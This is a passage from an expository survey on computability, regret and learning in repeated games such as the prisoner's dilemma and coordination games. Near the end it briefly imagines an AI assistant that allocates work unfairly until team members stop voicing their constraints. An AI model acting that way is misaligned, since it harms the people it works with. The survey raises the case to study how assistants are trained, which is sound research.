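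Dargaj and Simonsen use longer punishments. If the partner in their construction detects a mistake in round n, it defects until round n² and then cooperates again. After a mistake detected in round 1,000, a player's average payoff through round 1,000,000 is at most 1.004. Every program makes infinitely many mistakes, because if it made only finitely many, we could correct them with a table and get a program that makes none, which is impossible. The average payoff of any program therefore keeps falling back to about 1 or lower, however often the partner resumes cooperating.

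### Discounted payoffs

Nachbar and Zame proved that some computable partners have no computable best response under discounting either. Their result holds for a large class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. Dargaj and Simonsen describe these as two-player games with the same paradox as the prisoner's dilemma, in which rational players earn less than they would if both had to choose irrationally. Nachbar and Zame's conditions are sufficient, and they conjectured that the conditions are not necessary.

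The testing partner above would need changes in this setting. Defecting in a test round earns 5 instead of 3, and the partner may discover a wrong answer so late that the loss from punishment is smaller than this immediate gain. But *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996), which is mainly about players' beliefs, notes that every partner does have a best response under discounting.

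Under discounting, a program can get arbitrarily close to the best payoff against any known total partner. It can compute the partner's replies to every possible sequence of its own moves in the first N rounds, then choose the sequence that earns the most. Later rounds contribute at most 5δᴺ. If δ is 0.99, 619 rounds are enough to come within 0.01 of the best payoff. The resulting program is a list of 619 moves, but finding it this way means checking 2⁶¹⁹ sequences.

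Fortnow and Whang also have a negative result for discounted payoffs, but they require a single strategy to do well for all discount factors close to 1. A list of 619 moves may be good enough for one player but much too short for a more patient one.

With average payoffs, the loss also appears only in the long run. A program with a table of 20 answers can pass every test in the first million rounds. The proof guarantees that L fails test e, but that test may come extremely late. If we number programs in order of length, a 100-bit program has a number of about 2¹⁰⁰, so its test comes in round 2^(2¹⁰⁰). Many programs would fail much earlier, but the theorem does not guarantee that any program loses a noticeable amount within a realistic number of rounds.

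### Which games contain such partners

The testing partner works in any game that meets Dargaj and Simonsen's condition for average payoffs, because the gap between the player's highest payoff and its payoff against the most damaging move lets the partner both reward and punish the player. The player must also have at least two moves, since a player with one move has only one strategy, which is computable. Checking the condition takes one pass through the payoff table.

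Rock-paper-scissors does not meet the condition, because every move loses to some reply. A player who knows the partner's program can therefore compute each move and beat it. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn 3 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who goes for hare earns 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone earns 0. This game meets the condition, because the partner can limit the player to 1 by hunting hare.

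The testing partner in the prisoner's dilemma earns 0 a round against a best response, though it would earn at least 1 by always defecting. Knoblauch's partner is not known to be part of an equilibrium. In Nachbar and Zame's discounted games, by contrast, the partner and the best response form a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning they remain in equilibrium after any history.

Dargaj and Simonsen found when a partner's strategy can lack a computable best response under average payoffs. The player must have at least two moves, and the repeated game must have an equilibrium that gives the player more than it can get against the partner's most damaging move. In the prisoner's dilemma, we can start with two players who cooperate and punish any defection. Adding tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does not change each player's average payoff of 3. The best response passes the tests and averages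 3, while every program averages at most 1.

| Game | Highest payoff | Payoff against the most damaging move | Partner with no computable best response | Such a partner in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Deadlock | 3 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Stag hunt | 3 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

In Deadlock, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, for example with T = 3, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0. Each player can guarantee itself at least 2 by defecting, and only constant mutual defection gives both players an average of at least 2. Neither can therefore earn more than 2 in equilibrium, so a partner cannot reward correct answers.

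### Cooperation in games of common interest

Computability can also help players cooperate. Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, studied common interest games, in which one pair of payoffs is better for both players than every other pair. The stag hunt is an example. In the repeated game, two players who always hunt hare are in equilibrium, although both would earn more if they both hunted stag.

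Anderlini and Sabourian assume average payoffs, computable strategies, and a small probability that each player uses a program drawn at random instead of its intended one. The random draw can represent either a mistake or the partner's uncertainty about whom it is facing. They prove that as this probability goes to zero, the only equilibrium payoffs left are the best ones, here 3 each.

The proof needs several conditions on the random programs:

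- A program can compute the probability of each one.
- A program can estimate, as closely as desired, the total probability of those that may stop cooperating after they have cooperated once.
- Each random program gives a move after every history or after none.
- The possible random programs include enough that can signal an intention to cooperate.

A signalling program first departs from the strategy its partner expects. It then goes through a list of programs that might not keep cooperating, and in each round it makes a move that the next program on the list would not make. Members of Osherson and Montagna's society A show in a similar way that they are not one of the earlier targets. After enough rounds, the signalling program hunts stag forever.

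Suppose the signalling program has a probability of one in a million, and the uncooperative programs it has not yet ruled out have a total probability of one in 100 million. The partner must then assign probability at least 100/101 to the player continuing to hunt stag, so its best reply is to hunt stag too. Since a player could earn close to 3 by signalling, it must earn close to 3 in any equilibrium. The number of programs to rule out depends on the signalling program's own probability, so the program uses the recursion theorem to obtain its own code and look up that probability.

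*Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) explains that the argument depends on the partner wanting to cooperate once it expects cooperation. But in the prisoner's dilemma, a partner who is sure that the signaller will always cooperate does best by defecting, which earns the partner 5 a round and the signaller 0.

A player might instead try to signal that it will cooperate only if its partner does. But it could earn more by cooperating in only two rounds out of five and threatening to defect forever unless its partner always cooperates. A partner that believes the threat does better to give in, which earns it 1.2 a round, than to refuse, which earns it at most 1. If the partner gives in, the player earns 4.2 a round. Both players could try this, but they cannot both succeed, because their average payoffs add up to at most 6. This conflict does not arise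 in a common interest game, where the same outcome is best for both players.

Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, argue that the result for common interest games comes mainly from restrictions on what players may believe rather than from computability itself. For each cooperative program, they construct an "alter ego" that behaves identically as long as the partner sticks to a poor equilibrium, but punishes forever if the partner departs from it. If the alter ego is much more likely than the original, no series of moves can convince the partner that trying to cooperate is safe. In one of their games, where the best payoffs are 3 each, this allows an equilibrium with payoffs close to 2. Anderlini and Sabourian's third condition excludes some of these alter egos because the programs they copy may get stuck, and so give a move after some histories but not others.

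Evans and Thomas also show that a single punishing program can be enough to bring about cooperation, even when strategies don't have to be computable. Their program cooperates until its partner fails to, then punishes long enough to bring the partner's average payoff close to the minimum, and then cooperates again. If the best payoff is 3 and the minimum is 0, a failure in round 10 leads to 291 rounds of punishment, and one in round 100 leads to 29,901. Even a partner that thinks it is unlikely to be facing this program has a reason to try cooperating. This works in common interest games where the punisher could not hold its partner to a lower payoff by randomising.

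Even in these games, choosing an optimal program may not be computable, since some partners in the stag hunt have no computable best response. Anderlini and Sabourian therefore prefer to see their equilibria as the result of learning or evolution in a population of programs, rather than of deliberate choice by each player.

### Partners with limited memory

As Nachbar and Zame pointed out, a program can always find a best response to a finite automaton. The automaton is always in one of finitely many states, and the player's move determines the next state. With average payoffs, a best response leads the automaton to the most profitable cycle of states that the player can still reach and repeats it forever. A program that knows the automaton's code can find this cycle by checking every cycle that does not visit a state twice.

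If the player doesn't know which automaton it is facing, it has to explore, and it may make a mistake it cannot undo. Gilboa and Samet showed in 1989 that one program can play a best response to every automaton in which each state remains reachable from every other. This excludes GRIM, which never cooperates again after a defection. Fortnow and Whang extended the result to all finite automata by requiring only that the program be eventually optimal.

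Learning can still take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang's example is another partner with a password. It defects until the player has entered the password, and then cooperates as long as the player defects. An automaton with n states can check a password of n − 1 moves, and every learner will fail to enter some password of this length within the first 2^(n − 1) rounds. Against a partner with 31 states, a learner can therefore spend more than a billion rounds earning at most 1 per round, when the best response would soon earn 5 per round.

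Limiting the computing time per round to a polynomial in the length of the record does not rule out such a learner. The learner can play a simple strategy until the record is long enough for that limit to allow a search that takes time exponential in the size of the partner. But it still needs an exponential number of rounds.

Fortnow and Whang found a learner for matching pennies that needs only polynomially many rounds and polynomial time against any deterministic automaton. The player can win each round whatever the partner plays, so the partner cannot withhold a reward. Each loss also gives the learner new information about the automaton, whereas a wrong password in the prisoner's dilemma reveals almost nothing except that it was wrong.

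Real programs have limited memory, so a best response to one is always computable in principle. But a program with one kilobyte of memory can have 2⁸¹⁹² states, far too many to check one by one, and a small part of that memory is enough to store a password that nobody could find by trial and error.

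## Partners that keep adapting

The partners in the last section follow fixed tests, but a partner that is also learning may keep changing for as long as the game lasts. A learner that gets a poor result therefore cannot tell whether waiting longer would lead to a better one.

One way to judge a learner is by its regret, the average payoff it loses compared with the best strategy on some list. Researchers call the strategies on the list experts, though an expert can be as simple as always defecting. External regret takes the partner's moves as given, and asks how much more the best expert would have earned against exactly those moves. Adaptive regret also counts how the partner would have reacted. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, define it as

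max V(e, φ) − V(π, φ),

where V(π, φ) is the average payoff of a learner π against a partner φ, and the maximum is over all experts e on the list.

The two measures can favour opposite behaviour. Tit-for-tat cooperates first, then copies its partner's previous move. The table shows how two learners do against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma when the experts are "always cooperate" and "always defect".

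| Learner | Average payoff | External regret | Adaptive regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Always defects | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The cooperator has an external regret of 2 because defecting against an endless series of cooperative moves would have earned 5. But tit-for-tat would have stopped cooperating in response. *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (Powers and Shoham, 2004) points out that a learner can avoid external regret against tit-for-tat only by defecting.

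### One wrong first move

Adaptive regret is the better measure when partners react, but no learner can always avoid it. In an example by Loftin and Oliehoek, the learner chooses Left or Right, and the partner chooses Left, Right or Safe. The table's rows are the learner's moves, and its entries are the learner's payoffs.

| | Left | Right | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 1 |

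One possible partner plays Left as long as the learner does. If the learner ever plays Right, this partner plays Safe from then on. A second possible partner does the same with Left and Right swapped. Game theorists call such strategies grim triggers, because they punish a single wrong move forever, as GRIM does in the prisoner's dilemma.

A learner that knew its partner would earn 2 a round. But any first move is wrong for one of the two partners. If the learner plays Left first with probability p, it averages at most 1 + p against the first partner and 2 − p against the second. It can therefore guarantee at most 3/2 against both, by tossing a fair coin, which leaves an adaptive regret of 1/2. The partners with passwords described earlier cause the same difficulty.

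Even a partner that wants to cooperate might realistically use a grim trigger. Loftin and Oliehoek note that it could reasonably retreat to a safe strategy if the learner's first moves are not what it expected.

### Longer and longer tests

*How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment* (2003) gives a condition under which a learner can avoid adaptive regret. De Farias and Megiddo call a partner flexible if each expert e has a long-run value μₑ such that, when the learner starts to follow e after any history, its average payoff over the next s rounds is within c/sʳ of μₑ in expectation. The constants c and r, with r greater than 1/4, must be the same for every history.

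Tit-for-tat is flexible. If the learner starts to cooperate, only its first-round payoff can differ from 3, so its average payoff over s rounds is off by at most 3/s. If it starts to defect, the average is off by at most 4/s. GRIM is not flexible, because constant cooperation averages 3 if the learner has never defected and 0 if it has.

The strategic experts algorithm by de Farias and Megiddo plays in phases and follows one expert throughout each phase.

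1. In phase i, it picks an expert at random with probability 1/i. Otherwise it picks the expert with the highest average payoff so far.
2. It follows this expert for as many rounds as the number of times it has now picked it. The first test of an expert lasts one round, the second two rounds, and so on.
3. It then updates the expert's average payoff over all the rounds in which it has followed that expert.

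The tests have to get longer because short ones can mislead. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and the learner alternates between testing an expert that always defects and one that always cooperates. Switching to defection earns the learner 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, while switching to cooperation earns 0 in the first round and 3 in each later round.

| Length of test | Average for "always defect" | Average for "always cooperate" |
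|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 1.04 | 2.97 |

Cooperation does better only in tests of at least four rounds. The early tests also count towards the averages, but their weight shrinks as longer tests follow. The algorithm never stops picking experts at random, but does so less and less often, on average about 7 times in the first thousand phases and 14 in the first million.

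One of the algorithm's guarantees holds for any partner. In the long run, its average payoff is at least as high as its average over the rounds in which it followed any given expert. This guarantee is weak against GRIM, because after the first defection every expert earns at most 1 a round. If the partner is flexible, however, the test results approach the long-run values μₑ. The algorithm then does as well as if it had followed the best expert from the start, so it has no adaptive regret.

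### Partners that take longer and longer to change

Many ordinary learning rules are not flexible. In fictitious play, a rule from 1951, a player counts how often its partner has made each move and plays the best response to these frequencies. In the coordination game, the best response is the time the partner has chosen more often. If a learner comes Early for 1,000 days and then switches to Late, a partner that uses fictitious play keeps coming Early for about another 1,000 days. A learner that tests Late for 500 days earns nothing, although Late would average 1 in the long run. After a million days of Early, it would earn nothing even in a test of 500,000 days. So no constants c and r work for every history.

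Loftin and Oliehoek introduced a weaker condition that allows for such partners. A partner is open-ended if following an expert forever leads to the same average payoff whatever has happened before, however long this takes. Every flexible partner is open-ended, but grim triggers are not. Fictitious play is also open-ended when both players have the same payoffs and each expert repeats a single move, because the repeated move eventually outweighs everything else in the record.

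A learner can recover from any mistake against an open-ended partner. Once it found out which expert was best, it could wait a million rounds before following it and still have no adaptive regret. Fictitious play is an easy partner in the coordination game, since a learner who always comes Early averages 1 against it. But two players who both use fictitious play can fail to meet at all. This happens if they open with different times and each repeats its last choice when the counts are equal, because both then switch after the first day and every two days after that.

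### Learners that settle and learners that keep exploring

Loftin and Oliehoek proved that no learner can avoid adaptive regret against every open-ended partner. Their proof uses a coordination game with N moves, in which the players earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each expert repeats one of the N moves. Any learner averages 1/N against a partner that moves at random, and the proof constructs cooperative partners that look random to a particular learner.

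Suppose the learner is certain to settle on one move eventually. Then for any δ > 0, there is a round τ by which it has settled with probability at least 1 − δ when its partner plays at random. There must also be some move m, out of the N available, that it settles on with probability at most 1/N. Consider a partner that plays at random up to round τ. After that, it plays m whenever the learner played m in the previous round, and otherwise continues at random.

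A learner that always played m would average 1 against this partner. But a learner that has settled on another move faces only random play, so it averages 1/N and never detects that the partner has become cooperative. Its adaptive regret is at least (N − 2)/N − δ.

A learner that never settles does no better against a partner that waits longer than the learner does. Whenever the learner switches to a new move, this partner works out a waiting time that the learner will almost certainly not outlast. It plays at random for that long and only then starts to match. Keeping to any one move forever would earn an average of 1, but the learner nearly always switches too soon. The partner chooses its waiting times so that the learner has a chance of at most δ/2 of outlasting the first, δ/4 of outlasting the second, and so on. The chance that the learner ever outlasts one is therefore at most δ, and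 its adaptive regret is at least (N − 1)/N − δ.

The strategic experts algorithm never stops exploring, so a partner of this kind defeats it. The algorithm's tests keep getting longer, but the partner can predict their length and wait even longer.

A learner could also toss a coin at the start to decide whether it will ever settle. Let γ be the probability that it never does. The partner that becomes cooperative after round τ then causes a regret of at least (N − 2)/N − γ − δ, and the partner that asks for more patience causes at least γ((N − 1)/N − δ). Raising γ lowers one bound but raises the other. It follows that for any learner, one of the two partners causes an adaptive regret of at least

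½((N − 2)/N − δ)².

The table gives the bounds when δ is close to zero.

| Number of moves N | Learner that settles | Learner that never settles | Any learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.48 |

As with the contrarian, we first fix a learner and then build a partner against it. Unlike the testing partner in the prisoner's dilemma, this partner need not defeat everybody. After round τ, for example, the first partner above will match anyone who plays m twice in a row. The theorem also gives no reason to expect that a learner will often meet a partner that fits its weaknesses so exactly.

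The theorem also applies to open-ended regret, which Loftin and Oliehoek define by comparing the learner with what an expert could still earn after the worst possible history. This measure doesn't penalise a learner for setting off a grim trigger. In the example with Left and Right, either expert averages only 1 after the worst history, and every learner averages at least that. But with an open-ended partner, an expert's long-run average is the same after every history, so the two kinds of regret are equal.

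### Can the partner be a program?

The partner that becomes cooperative after round τ is always a program, since its behavior depends only on τ and m. The partner that requires more patience is a program if the learner is a program that is certain never to settle, because the partner can simulate the learner further and further ahead until a switch is likely enough. But if the learner may settle after some histories, this simulation can run forever. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore proved their general theorem only for partners that need not be computable. They left open whether some program avoids adaptive regret against every computable open-ended partner.

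A short argument shows that the answer is no for deterministic programs, even with only two moves. Suppose a total deterministic player L plays against its contrarian.

If L eventually settles on Early, its partner can make the contrarian's moves up to that point and then come Late forever, whatever L does. L sees the same record as it would against the contrarian, so it keeps coming Early and averages 0, while always coming Late would average 1. The same argument works with the times swapped.

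If L never settles on one time, its partner can play as the contrarian for as long as the learner makes the moves L would make. After the learner's first different move, the partner always copies the learner's previous move. Both experts keep to one time, so each eventually departs from L's moves and averages 1. L never departs from its own moves, so it averages 0.

In both cases the partner is computable and open-ended, and L's adaptive regret is 1, the highest possible. The open question therefore concerns only programs that toss coins, and it still appears unanswered.

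A proof of a negative answer for these programs would have to use the fact that the learner is computable, because Leshno and Sudan's universal strategy, which need not be computable, has no adaptive regret against any computable partner that eventually matches anyone who keeps playing the right move.

### Partners whose memory fades

Later work has obtained positive results by limiting how long the past can affect the partner. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024) studied games in which moves also change the state of play. They used policy regret, a relative of adaptive regret for a finite number of rounds T. They showed that learning cannot be efficient if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes its way of reacting over time. Even against an opponent with limited memory and a fixed way of reacting, learning remains hard if the learner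 has exponentially many strategies. But if such an opponent also reacts similarly to similar strategies, a learner can keep its total regret to the order of √T, so its regret per round falls towards zero.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) also relies on a limit to the opponent's memory. Once the learner has kept to one policy for m episodes, the opponent's response to it no longer changes, so the learner knows how long to test each policy. A partner that can keep adapting indefinitely can keep the learner from knowing this.

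The closest successor to Loftin and Oliehoek's work is *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026). Its measure, repeated policy regret, compares the learner with strategies that may change during the game. Two players who both use tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma have almost no regret by this measure. With the payoffs in the paper's example, each earns 0.6 a round, compared with 0.2 for players who minimise external regret and end up defecting.

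Liu and colleagues proved that a learner cannot keep this regret low in general if its partner can tell all histories apart. The strategies in the comparison must also have imperfect memories, and must not change too quickly. Limiting players' memory to the last few rounds is not enough, because they can carry information forward in their own moves. GRIM, for example, needs to remember only one round. It defects if either player defected in the previous round, so its own defection makes it defect again in the next.

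A partner's memory must therefore fade. If two histories agree in the last L rounds, earlier differences may change the probability of any move only by a factor between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, where γ is less than 1. With γ = 1/2, earlier differences can change these probabilities by up to about 3 per cent when the last four rounds agree, and about 0.1 per cent when the last nine agree.

This excludes ordinary tit-for-tat, which always cooperates after some histories and always defects after others. A version that makes random mistakes can meet the condition. But one of the efficient algorithms, which controls a simpler version of the regret, requires γ to be at most 1/8 in a two-player game. The partner can then hardly react to the learner. At the most extreme, it cooperates with probability 8/15 after the learner cooperates and 7/15 after the learner defects.

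### Partners that adapt for a reason

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest a different approach, in which the partner reacts to the learner only if it expects to gain by doing so. In one version, the partner's program must be a best response to its beliefs about the learner, and no other best response can be shorter. If the partner is sure that the learner will always play Left, this rules out the grim trigger, because "always play Left" is a shorter program that earns as much. If the partner thinks Left and Right are equally likely, a longer program that adapts can earn more.

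In another version, Loftin and Oliehoek place strategies on levels. Level 0 strategies do not react, level 1 strategies are best responses to level 0 strategies, and so on up to some limit. This might exclude the pathological partners in the proof, since they may not be a best response to anything a learner would plausibly do. Loftin and Oliehoek left finding learners with guarantees against partners who use these leveled strategies to future work.

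Powers and Shoham had earlier proposed that a learner should aim for the best payoff only against a stated class of partners. In their approach, known as targeted learning, a learner has to meet three requirements, each to within a small amount ε and with high probability:

- Against any member of the target class, it averages as much as a best response.
- Against its own copy, it averages at least as much as in some equilibrium of the single-round game that no other equilibrium improves on.
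- Against anyone else, it averages at least the amount it can guarantee itself in a single round.

The number of rounds this takes may grow only polynomially as ε shrinks.

Their own algorithm targets partners that draw every move from the same fixed distribution. It begins as a "bully", committing to the strategy that gives it the highest payoff if the partner best-responds. If the partner's moves look as if they come from a fixed distribution, it switches to a best response. Otherwise it keeps bullying if the payoff is high, and responds to the partner's recent moves if not. When its average payoff falls below the amount it can guarantee, it plays the safe strategy for a while. The time it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε³, so halving ε multiplies the time by eight.

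Powers and Shoham tested the algorithm in tournaments of 200,000 rounds over a large collection of games. In the last 20,000 rounds, it earned more than the other learning algorithms against every type of opponent except a copy of itself, against which it came a close second. It always gave in to a pure bully, so the bully did better in games such as Chicken, where each player wants the other to yield.

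The requirement on play between copies is weak in the prisoner's dilemma, because two copies that always defect satisfy it. The target class here also excludes tit-for-tat and every other partner that reacts. A larger class that includes other learners is hard to define, because their behaviour depends on what they expect from the learner.

### Learning a population's conventions

A learner may be able to watch possible partners play each other before it meets one. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations*, use the example of an AI assistant in a hospital. An experienced surgeon may prefer to operate quickly and an inexperienced one cautiously. Two surgeons who have never worked together can still work out each other's preferences because they learned shared conventions in training. Each round of the game represents a whole operation,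 and each player's payoffs depend on its private type, here its experience.

A population is called socially intelligent if its members are consistent and compatible. Consistent members each have low external regret against any partner. Compatible members do about as well, in any pairing, as in a single-round equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. Like targeted learning, social intelligence does not require cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Consistency even rules out lasting cooperation there, since a player that cooperates has positive external regret.

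The learner receives K recordings of games between members, along with the players' types. It then plays a member whose type it does not know. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues judge the learner by its altruistic regret, which is how much less the partner earns than it would in whichever of these best equilibria is worst for the partner.

Consistency alone is not enough. In one of their examples, each player's payoff depends only on the other player's move. The learner can give its partner a payoff of 2 or 4 each round, but which move gives 4 depends on the partner's type. The partner's own moves don't affect its payoff, so they need not reveal its type. The learner can only guess which move gives 4, however many recordings it has, and it is wrong half the time.

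Compatibility is not enough either, because members may recognise each other by a secret handshake. Suppose there are 11 moves, and each member begins with a random sequence of six moves from the first ten. The other player must answer this challenge with the right move in round seven, which is determined by a fixed rule that the learner does not know. If the answer is wrong, the member plays the 11th move for the rest of the game, which earns it nothing.

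There are a million possible challenges, and the learner can get the answers from recordings only for the challenges they contain. By Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' lower bound, even with 900,000 recordings the learner makes its partner lose, on average, at least 17 per cent of the highest possible payoff in the remaining rounds. With ten million recordings, the bound is still 1.7 per cent. An earlier version of this work, *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024), connects this case with the impossibility theorem. Even if we exclude grim triggers, members that are compatible but not consistent can respond to a mistake with behaviour that no learner can handle.

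When the members are both consistent and compatible, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues propose that the learner imitate a member for only a short period and then commit to a fixed strategy. At the end of this period, the learner picks one of the imitation rounds at random and notes the partner's move j. It then calculates how often it made each of its own moves in the imitation rounds where the partner played j. For the rest of the game, it draws its moves at random with these frequencies.

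The partner could now match its average payoff from those rounds by repeating j, and because it is consistent, it cannot do much worse. Averaged over the random choice of j, the partner therefore does nearly as well as it did during the imitation period, when compatibility ensured a good result.

The number of recordings the learner needs depends on the length t of the imitation period. With N moves, imperfect imitation adds at most

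N^(2(t+1)) · t · log K / K

to the altruistic regret per round. With two moves and five rounds of imitation, ten million recordings bring this down to about 0.03. With ten rounds of imitation, it takes about 30 billion. To get the same guarantee by imitating a member for a full game of 100 rounds, the learner would need more than 10⁶² recordings.

This works only if members reach a good result within the short period. A consistent member can spend a small share of the game on a handshake and, if the handshake fails, may then play without revealing its type. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used this to prove that the number of recordings the learner needs can still grow exponentially with the length of the handshake. Without recordings, no strategy can reliably cooperate with every socially intelligent population.

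Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin (2025), in *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents*, apply the same model to AI assistants trained on human conversations. They imagine an assistant that keeps allocating work unfairly until its team members stop mentioning their personal constraints. A human colleague might never have caused that reaction, so the training conversations may contain no example of how to deal with it. They therefore argue that direct imitation may not be the best training goal for such assistants.

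## Bayesian players who must foresee one another

A Bayesian player begins with a probability for each strategy its partner might be using. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round and plays a best response to them. Since a strategy specifies how to play after every history, these probabilities also describe how the partner will react and learn. Payoffs in this section are discounted.

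In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) assumed that each Bayesian player's belief contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy its partner is using. They showed that each player then eventually forecasts the rest of the game almost correctly, and that play approaches that of an epsilon-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than a small amount, epsilon, by changing alone.

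### Why the forecasts become accurate

Suppose the partner's strategy is deterministic and the player initially gives it a probability of 1/1000. The player must then give the partner's actual moves in the first n rounds a combined probability of at least 1/1000, however large n is. This combined probability is the product of the probabilities the player gave to each actual move just before seeing it. Each probability of 1/2 or less at least halves the product, so there can be at most nine of them. Probabilities of 90 per cent or less can occur in at most 65 rounds.

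The majority-vote learner makes few mistakes for the same reason, though it gives the remaining players equal votes instead of weighting them as a Bayesian does. As with elimination, the bad rounds can occur at any time. But the product of the player's forecasts never falls below 1/1000, so from some round on the forecasts must multiply to nearly 1. The player is then almost certain of the partner's entire future, not only its next move. If the partner randomises, the player learns the correct probabilities of the partner's moves instead of the moves themselves.

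An example adapted from Goyal and Janssen shows how much the grain of truth matters. In the coordination game, a player believes that its partner will come Late for some number of days and then Early forever. Each day, if the partner has not yet switched, the player assigns probability 2/3 to a switch that day. The partner actually always comes Late. The player gives this zero probability, so it expects Early every day, comes Early, and never meets its partner. If the player instead gives "always Late" a probability of 1/1000 and scales down its other probabilities, it comes Late from the seventh day on.

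There are uncountably many strategies, but a belief can give positive probability to only countably many of them. Goyal and Janssen therefore argue that players with suitable beliefs must already share some convention about which strategies are worth considering. If the players are programs, a belief can give positive probability to every computable strategy, because there are only countably many. The harder problem is that a best response to such a belief may not be computable.

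### What the players may never find out

Players can forecast each other's actual moves correctly and still remain wrong about what would happen if they played differently. Suppose two players cooperate unconditionally in the prisoner's dilemma, and each believes that the other is GRIM with probability 0.8 and an unconditional cooperator with probability 0.2. With a discount factor of 0.9, defecting would earn an expected 0.8 × 1.4 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.12, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. So both cooperate forever, forecast every move correctly, and never learn which kind of partner they have.

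These two players are not in equilibrium, since either could earn 5 a round by defecting. But two GRIM players, who are in equilibrium, would make the same moves. The survey *Belief Learning* explains that this pattern is general. Kalai and Lehrer's players approach the moves of some equilibrium, and changing only what they would do after histories that do not occur makes their strategies an approximate equilibrium.

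The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium this will be. In the coordination game, it could be the one in which both players toss a coin every day.

### Cooperating until a chosen round

Kalai and Lehrer illustrated their condition with a prisoner's dilemma example, which Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) restate in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Each player plans either to cooperate until a chosen round and defect from then on, or to cooperate forever. Under every plan, the player defects forever once its partner has defected, so the plan to cooperate forever is GRIM.

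A player who believes that its partner has such a plan always has a best response of the same kind. Once either player has defected, the partner will defect forever, so the player should too. Before that, the player only has to choose when to defect first. Any belief that gives positive probability to every such plan therefore has a grain of truth.

Whether the players cooperate depends on the probability they assign to "forever". The table shows the discounted payoffs in the usual prisoner's dilemma when both players have cooperated so far and the discount factor is 0.9.

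| When the partner plans to defect first | Player cooperates until betrayed | Player defects now | Gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| This round | 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Next round | 1.11 | 1.4 | −0.29 |
| In two rounds | 1.30 | 1.4 | −0.10 |
| In three rounds | 1.47 | 1.4 | 0.07 |

The worst case is a partner who will defect in the next round. If w is the probability of "forever", cooperating is better than defecting now whatever the other probabilities are, provided that

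1.6w ≥ 0.29(1 − w).

This holds when w is at least 0.29/1.89, or about 15.3 per cent. Each round of cooperation rules out one more plan, which raises w, so a player above this threshold stays above it and cooperates until betrayed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a probability of about 1.5 per cent is enough.

Two players who both start with w at 20 per cent will therefore cooperate forever. Suppose instead that each is nearly certain that the other will first defect in round 100, and spreads a tiny probability over all the other plans. Each then wants to defect one round earlier, so both defect in round 99 and every later round. Both beliefs contain a grain of truth, and from round 100 on both players correctly foresee mutual defection.

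### Nachbar's three requirements

The set of plans in this example is convenient because it contains a best response to every belief about it, but it leaves out tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperators and nearly everything else. We would like to start from a broader set without building an equilibrium into it. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) proves that this is impossible for a large class of games, generalising a theorem Nachbar published in 1997. The new theorem concerns two sets of strategies, which we can think of as those each player considers possible for the other, and three requirements on them.

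The sets are learnable if, whenever both players use strategies from them, each comes to forecast the other's next move about as well as if it knew the other's strategy. The forecasts may fail in some rounds as long as the share of such rounds goes to zero. This condition is weaker than Kalai and Lehrer's. For example, a player may believe that its partner tosses a biased coin every round and that every bias is equally likely. The player gives each exact bias zero probability, so its belief has no grain of truth. But after seeing 70 heads in 100 rounds, it forecasts heads with probability 71/102, and its forecast approaches the true bias as it sees more rounds.

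The sets are consistent if each player's set contains a best response to that player's belief, at least to within any small amount.

The remaining requirement is richness. Take any deterministic strategy in one player's set, and any rule that assigns a move of the other player to each of its moves, such as "heads when it plays tails, and tails when it plays heads". The other player's set must contain a deterministic strategy that follows this rule in almost every round when the two strategies play each other. For every randomising strategy in a player's set, the set must also contain a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomising strategy would make with at least some fixed positive probability.

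The idea is that a cautious player who considers some strategy possible should also consider a copy with its moves renamed, since the renaming takes only a few extra lines of code. The strategies with a memory of k rounds form a rich set, as do those that finite automata can play and those that programs can play. A rich set can also be very small. In a game with two moves, "always heads" and "always tails" form one.

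Nachbar proved that, in the games to which the theorem applies, no sets meet all three requirements, whatever the players' beliefs.

### The argument in matching pennies

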